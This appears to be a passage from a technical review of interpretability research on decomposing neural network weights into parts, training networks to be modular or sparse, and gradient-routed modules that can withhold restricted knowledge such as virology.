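Because a subcomponent reads one direction and writes another, researchers can change its effect by replacing the direction it writes. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They edited one of them so that the model would finish emoticons with "o", making surprised faces:

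$$W'=W-\Big(U_c+\alpha\frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|}\Big)V_c^\top$$

This replaces the old written direction $U_c$ with the direction $u_o$, which makes the token "o" more likely. Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The sign is negative because the value this subcomponent reads is also negative on emoticons, so the two signs cancel.

The edit made "o" much more likely, with some side effects. For comparison, the researchers trained small corrections to the same matrix with LoRA, a standard method for adapting models. With 10 examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed unrelated text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The hand edit's main advantage is that its author can say exactly what it changes. The researchers describe their example as cherry-picked, since they chose a task that a few subcomponents seemed to handle almost exclusively.

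### Decomposing only what matters for one task

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute. Even for this small transformer, the network that predicts importance has roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the transformer itself. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduces the compute by decomposing only the parts needed to process a chosen set of inputs.

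Their method trains on two streams of text. On the target texts, adversarial removal applies to the remainder too, so the subcomponents must do all the necessary computation. On ordinary texts, the remainder stays fully in place and does whatever the subcomponents don't. The ordinary texts are necessary because a subcomponent's behavior on a narrow set of inputs is weak evidence of what it would do on others. In a toy network with 100 mechanisms, the method recovered exactly the three that processed the chosen inputs, in about 500 training steps instead of 2,500.

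Vigouroux and Sharkey then targeted the decomposition of the four-layer model at CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these diverged from the original by about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other kind of text tested. The subcomponents are roughly sufficient for CSS, but they don't form a separable CSS module, because many are also active on other text and deleting them all would damage that too. Removing certain subcomponents that are rarely active on other text harmed CSS and left other languages unchanged, but nobody has shown that these selective subcomponents can handle CSS by themselves.

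The clearest separation came from a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its word representations. Python programmers often write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and the model had memorized both endings. The decomposition found 248 subcomponents. Removing some of them affected only the first ending, removing others affected only the second, and removing others affected both. Deleting the subcomponents specific to one ending erased that ending and left the model's behaviour on other text almost unchanged, with a divergence below 0.01. This is the pattern of a double dissociation, but between two memorized phrases rather than two skills.

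The researchers also swapped the written directions in two pairs of subcomponents, the only pairs they tried, and the model began to complete "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". Training had not optimised the subcomponents for swapping, so this is stronger evidence than deletion that they are part of the mechanism. When the researchers decomposed the model on the two prompts alone, without ordinary texts, the subcomponents reproduced the endings correctly, but removing them had heavy side effects.

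Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that short memorized phrases are easy targets. They also warn that if a model has several mechanisms for the same task, the decomposition may find only some of them and leave the others in the remainder.

### Larger models and activation features

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) presents an activation-supported method for larger models. It trains the pieces of a matrix to reproduce that matrix's own output, whereas VPD evaluates most of its pieces by the model's final output, which may be many layers away. The method also ties each piece to a feature of the model's activity, so that the piece switches on exactly when the feature is present.

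They compared the methods on one weight matrix from each of three models. In the intruder test, a language model is given four texts on which a piece is active and one from a different piece, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. The editing test removes the pieces that most affect a chosen feature and measures how much of the resulting change falls on that feature. The table gives this share as a multiple of the share when random pieces are removed.

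| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder test, activation-supported | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Intruder test, VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Editing, activation-supported | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Editing, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

On the two larger models, VPD's pieces were close to uninterpretable, and editing them was no more precise than editing at random. The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to VPD, because Cao and colleagues trained every method on 2 billion tokens, whereas the original decomposition of the four-layer model used about 13 billion. They also kept the same VPD loss settings for all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues say that the importance penalty usually needs tuning for each new model. Ignoring low importance values raised VPD's intruder score on GPT-2 to 53% but left it at 26% or less on the larger models. VPD evidently needs further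 development to work on such models.

The newer method's edits are not very precise either. In Qwen-3-8B, about 5% of the change fell on the intended feature, and the rest was spread over thousands of other features. On the same model, a plain transcoder, reinterpreted as a parameter decomposition, scored 60% on the intruder test, slightly above the new method.

Cao and colleagues also drop two of VPD's central requirements. Their pieces don't have to add up to the original weights, and unneeded pieces don't have to be removable in every combination. Adding these requirements to the transcoder generally made it worse, and their effects on VPD were mixed. But the requirements guard against the lookup table. A piece can also be easy to describe without being something the network uses separately. Cao and colleagues accept that the removal requirement may still be valuable for independent editing.

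They have some direct evidence that their pieces matter. In GPT-2 small, they decomposed all 72 matrices and recovered pieces that match known steps in how the model chooses between "Mary" and "John". Removing one pair of pieces from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern the pair was supposed to produce.

### Whether the components belong to the model

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* raises a doubt about all these methods.

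This 2026 paper points out that a learned decomposition may reflect its training objective rather than the model's own computation. If the components were part of that computation, repeated decompositions should find roughly the same ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition from different random starts and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart across runs. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the average similarity was 0.52 for the directions subcomponents read and 0.48 for those they write, compared with about 0.13 before training. For whole rank-one subcomponents it was 0.28, compared with 0.01. The agreement is far above chance, but many subcomponents differ from one run to the next. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions and no single correct one.

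The targeted method gave more consistent results. Vigouroux and Sharkey found strong agreement between runs from two random starts on the numpy and pandas prompts in the four-layer model. When they decomposed the model for each prompt separately, 69 of the 77 subcomponents from the joint decomposition had a close match. Narrow targets may allow fewer alternative decompositions.

None of this rules out that the objective itself creates some of the structure, since every run uses the same one. Decomposing a network with shuffled weights would show how many tidy, rarely used pieces the method finds when there is no learned structure to recover. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* avoids the problem by studying models trained to keep most of their weights at zero, whose remaining weights researchers can try to interpret directly.

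## Training networks to have separable parts

Researchers can build separation into a network during training instead of searching for it afterwards. One way is to keep most of the weights at zero. Other methods push the connections into groups, reserve some neurons for certain kinds of data, or make groups of neurons compete. These methods could produce networks that divide well even if ordinary ones don't. They also let researchers impose a structure and then check whether the parts have separate functions.

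### Encouraging clusters in image classifiers

Filan and colleagues tried two ways of lowering the n-cut. One uses the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, the matrix from which spectral clustering starts. If a graph consists of $k$ disconnected pieces, its $k$ smallest eigenvalues are zero. If the $k$th smallest is small but not zero, the graph can still be divided into $k$ parts with little weight between them. In the earlier four-neuron example, with weights of 3 inside the clusters and 1 between them, the second eigenvalue is 0.5. It would be 1 if all four weights were equal, and 0 if the weights between the clusters were 0.

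Training can push an eigenvalue down because it changes smoothly with the weights. For a symmetric version of the Laplacian, $L$, which has the same eigenvalues, the slope is

$$\frac{\partial \lambda_k}{\partial L_{ij}}=u_i u_j,$$

where $u_i$ is the number that the $k$th eigenvector assigns to neuron $i$. In effect, training strengthens connections between neurons with similar numbers and weakens the others.

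Filan and colleagues added the second, third and fourth eigenvalues to the loss. The computation was slow, so they trained a small perceptron on digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. The slowness came largely from a coding problem that they noticed only when the paper was nearly finished. The table gives averages over ten networks of each kind, with 12 clusters.

| Network | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all their shuffles | Test accuracy |
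|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Ordinary, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| With eigenvalue penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| With eigenvalue penalty, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

In the pruned networks, the penalty reduced the share of weight leaving a cluster from 59% to 46% but raised the error rate from 6.6% to 10.4%. Without pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut of the shuffled networks even more than that of the trained ones, so much of its effect there must have come from changing the sizes of the weights rather than arranging them in clusters.

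The other method changes only the starting weights. It gives each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, multiplies the weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and all other weights between hidden neurons by 0.6, and then trains the network as usual. These factors leave the average size of the weights unchanged. In full-sized MNIST perceptrons, this lowered the n-cut after pruning from 8.88 to 5.75, while accuracy stayed at about 98%. A weaker version, with a factor of 0.8 instead of 0.6, had little effect on convolutional networks, and after pruning none had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles.

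The perceptron result casts doubt on whether a task's structure can be inferred from the weights. The tags were unrelated to the digits, yet the networks classified digits as well as before with twice the usual share of weight inside clusters. The tagged groups might have taken on different functions during training, but Filan and colleagues did not test this by ablation.

### Separate wiring without separate functions

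Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, did test function. They divided the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix into $k$ clusters and measured how much of the weight stayed inside them. The 2024 version added up the weights themselves, so positive and negative values could cancel. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, squared them instead:

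$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\text{ in same cluster}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

Squaring the weights makes a division look cleaner. In the four-neuron example, three quarters of the absolute weight is within the clusters, but $C$ is $18/20$, or 0.9.

Randomly dividing a network into $k$ equal clusters gives a score of about $1/k$, and ordinarily trained networks did little better. A CIFAR-10 network scored about 0.6 with two clusters. Pythia-70m, a small language model, scored 0.60 with two clusters, 0.24 with four and 0.12 with eight. Golechha and colleagues call such clusters "highly enmeshed". These scores may be too low, because the published algorithm clusters a matrix's inputs and outputs separately and doesn't match each group of inputs to the outputs it feeds most strongly. But the conclusion fits the earlier results for perceptrons, in which most of the weight on a cluster's connections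 also went to neurons outside it.

They then trained networks with a term in the loss that rewards a high $C$. They assigned neurons to equal blocks arbitrarily, because a more careful choice brought no lasting benefit. The 2024 image networks reached a score of 0.99 and performed about as well as before. Two more passes of training raised Pythia-70m's four-cluster score from 0.24 to 0.97.

One experiment suggests that a network can be divided this way without changing how it solves a task. A one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113 solved the task completely, even with every component fully divided into clusters. Its internal representations of the numbers had much the same pattern of frequencies as those in ordinary networks, so it probably learned the same algorithm.

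Earlier versions of this research reported that clusters in the CIFAR-10 network specialised in particular classes. Golechha and colleagues switched off each of the four clusters, and also ran each with the other three switched off. One cluster seemed both necessary and sufficient for trucks, and another for deer, but they showed these results only for the clustered network. The latest version, retitled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, concludes that clustered networks have smaller circuits but no more task specialisation than ordinary ones.

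That comparison matters because even arbitrary blocks of an ordinary network would probably affect some classes more than others. If even dividing the wiring almost completely adds no specialisation, a slightly low n-cut in an ordinary network is very weak evidence of separate functions. Béna and Goodman found similar evidence in networks with two sparsely connected halves.

The loss also does not reward the clusters for doing different things. In the CIFAR-10 network, the clustered layer sits between two ordinary layers, so every cluster can receive all the image's features, and the output layer can combine all four clusters. Four nearly identical clusters would score as well on $C$ as four with different functions.

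Golechha and colleagues pruned ordinary and clustered networks for one class at a time and counted the weights left in each resulting circuit. The ordinary network's circuits had on average 61% more weights than the clustered network's on CIFAR-10, and about 38% more on MNIST. But dividing a layer into four equal clusters leaves it with only about a quarter of its connections, so there are fewer for a circuit to keep. Smaller circuits are easier to study, although two classes could still share the same one.

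The GPT-2 small test doesn't help settle the question, because the 2025 paper interprets it in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, the clustered model could make most predictions with only one or two of its four clusters, which might indicate specialisation. But three of the four clusters could often each make the right prediction alone, according to an appendix, which would be redundancy.

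### Transformers with very few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code with a strict limit on the number of connections, without assigning neurons to groups. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept during the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero could return if a later update made it large enough.

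The limit applied to the number of nonzero weights, so the researchers could make a model wider without adding connections, giving it more neurons over which to spread its concepts. They also allowed at most a quarter of the values at each point in the network to be nonzero. A separate dense table stored which tokens tend to follow which, so the sparse weights did not have to store this information.

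To compare circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model had to choose between two continuations. One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they trained a mask over nodes, which are individual neurons and the channels through which layers read and write. The mask kept as few nodes as possible while holding the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. They fixed each deleted node at its average value instead of setting it to zero, then counted the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

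The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. Part of this difference comes from how Gao and colleagues counted connections. Their mask removes nodes, not single connections, so a dense circuit keeps every weight between its remaining nodes, including useless ones. If ten nodes feed ten others in a dense model, all 100 connections count, even if few of them matter. Gao and colleagues say it would be better to prune connections directly.

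The quotation-mark circuit has only 12 nodes and nine connections. One early neuron detects an opening quotation mark, whether single or double, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

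Across the tasks, the circuits worked with every other node fixed at its average value, and removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged performance. The circuits are therefore sufficient and necessary for their tasks, but their components may also serve other purposes. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the quotation-mark task uses only nine of them.

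A circuit for nested brackets was tested differently, by using it to predict the model's mistakes. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal, and the full model did begin to close nested lists incorrectly as they grew longer. This correct prediction about new inputs is good evidence that the circuit describes what the model does. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may use a similar method.

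Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, for both training and use. Making a model sparser simplifies its circuits but makes it less capable. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights simplifies its circuits and makes it more capable, but the team had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states that large parts of these models' computation remain uninterpreted. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that many of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

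Gao and colleagues also tried to connect sparse circuits to an existing dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one and translated that change into the dense model's activity. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

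The dense model therefore uses information about the kind of quotation mark, and the bridge provides a direction that changes this information. But this direction can combine many of the dense model's neurons, and the researchers trained the sparse model and the bridges to match the dense model, so a compact circuit in the sparse model does not mean that the dense model has one.

### Modules that learn from chosen data

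Gradient routing lets researchers choose which weights learn from which examples, giving them more control over what each part of a network does. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used this idea to develop gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) at AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. They wanted a single model that could, for example, provide advanced virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else.

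One training method adds a small group of neurons to every feed-forward layer for each restricted subject, such as virology. When the model reads virology text, it uses its general weights and its virology neurons to predict the next token. Training on that text updates the virology neurons more often than the general weights, which are sometimes frozen. On general text, training occasionally switches on one subject's added neurons at random, so that the model works well with or without them. Deleting the virology neurons afterwards should remove what the model learned from the virology texts.

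The natural baseline is a model that never saw the restricted texts. In a test with children's stories on 48 topics, a GRAM model with 26 million parameters had separate modules for four of the topics. With one module switched on, or none, it performed almost identically to a model trained from scratch without the topics whose modules were off. GRAM needed a single training run to match all five baselines (one for each module and one for no modules).

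A more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. The training data included about 40 million tokens on each of these subjects and 16 billion tokens of general text. Deleting modules removed the corresponding abilities nearly as well as leaving those subjects out of the training data, and general performance stayed close to that of a model trained on all the data.

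Roland and colleagues then tried to restore the missing abilities by further training, a test that Pochinkov and Schoots had considered too resource-intensive for selective pruning. The GRAM models resisted this retraining about as well as models that had never seen the restricted data. A model treated with MaxEnt, a method for unlearning after training, recovered almost completely. LoRA performed much like GRAM when the researchers trained a model without the restricted data and then added a separate set of LoRA weights for each subject.

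GRAM did better than LoRA when several modules were switched on at once. Its virology performance stayed the same with all four modules active, whereas combining the LoRA weights lowered performance in every category. Because GRAM's four modules combine well, switching each one on or off gives 16 possible versions of the model.

GRAM also worked in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. After losing their virology module, larger models fell further behind equally large models trained on all the data, but they still predicted virology text better than smaller ones. Deleting a module therefore doesn't limit a large model to a small one's knowledge of the subject. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they could help someone carry out a dangerous task, and the researchers have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions.

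These parts are selective but can't work alone, because the virology neurons depend on the general weights to process a sentence. They show that a transformer can keep several kinds of knowledge apart with little loss of general performance, so if ordinary models mix them, it's not because separation would make the models much worse. But they aren't evidence that ordinary models do the same, because in ordinary training every text can update all the weights.

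One result suggests how separation might develop with less control. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data and kept all the modules active while the model learned from those texts. The relevant module still learned far more from them than the modules for unrelated subjects did. Deleting a module then removed its ability more completely than filtering the labelled texts out of the training data, because the filtered model had still learned from the unlabelled ones. It seems that once some neurons have begun to specialise, new knowledge of the same kind tends to go to them. Labelled data started this process in GRAM, but an ordinary model might have nothing to start it.

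### Blocks that compete for images

In August 2026, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, tried to make specialisation begin without telling any part of the network what to learn. They divided a layer of an image classifier into equal blocks of neurons. For each image, only the block with the strongest total activity stays on, and the others become zero. The strengths also determine a probability $q_k(x)$ for each block $k$ on image $x$, and training minimises the usual classification loss plus a multiple of

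$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{route}}=\underbrace{\tfrac1B\sum_x H(q(x))}_{\text{indecision per image}}-\underbrace{H(\bar q)}_{\text{variety across images}}.$$

Here $B$ is the number of images in a batch, $\bar q$ is the average of their block probabilities, and $H$ is entropy, which is 0 when one block has all the probability and $\ln 4\approx1.39$ when four blocks share it equally. If every image has all its probability on the same block, both terms are 0. If every image has all its probability on one block and each of the four blocks gets a quarter of the images, the loss reaches its minimum of −1.39. In a variant used for most experiments, the blocks can also compete for neurons.

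On 100 classes from ImageNet, the network with four competing blocks was 57.8% accurate, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. Mutual information measures how much the choice of block reveals about an image's class, and ranges from 0 to 1.39 for four blocks. It was 0.65 with competition, 0.04 in the ordinary network and 0.05 in a network trained with Golechha and colleagues' loss. The network with competition tended to use the same block for related classes, such as breeds of dog. But Rossigneux and Haroun trained only this network to make clear choices between blocks, so the comparison favours it.

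Their ablation test is more informative. They assigned each class to the block selected most often for its images. In the networks without competition, they counted the most active block as the selected one. They then removed one block at a time and compared the accuracy lost on that block's classes with the accuracy lost on all other classes, both in percentage points.

| Hidden layer | Training | Lost on own classes | Lost on other classes | Difference |
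|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Competing blocks | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Second | Golechha and colleagues' loss | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Second | Ordinary | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Third | Competing blocks | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Third | Golechha and colleagues' loss | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Third | Ordinary | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

Competition had a clear effect only in the third layer. In the second layer, arbitrary blocks of the ordinary network showed almost the same difference as the competing blocks. This is unsurprising, since a block that responds strongly to a class will often matter more for that class, however the network was trained.

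The network trained with Golechha and colleagues' loss shows a larger difference than the ordinary network in both layers, which seems to conflict with their conclusion that clustering doesn't increase specialisation. But its classes were divided very unevenly between blocks. In the third layer, they were spread as if divided evenly between only 1.7 blocks, compared with almost four for the competing blocks. One or two dominant blocks may therefore account for much of the effect.

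Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version that kept the routing loss but left all four blocks active. Its blocks came to prefer different classes, much like those of the other competing network. But when they kept only the preferred block for each image, the network lost much of its accuracy, because the blocks had learned to rely on each other. In an ordinary model, every group of neurons also stays active throughout training, so the groups could have equally clear preferences and still be unable to work alone.
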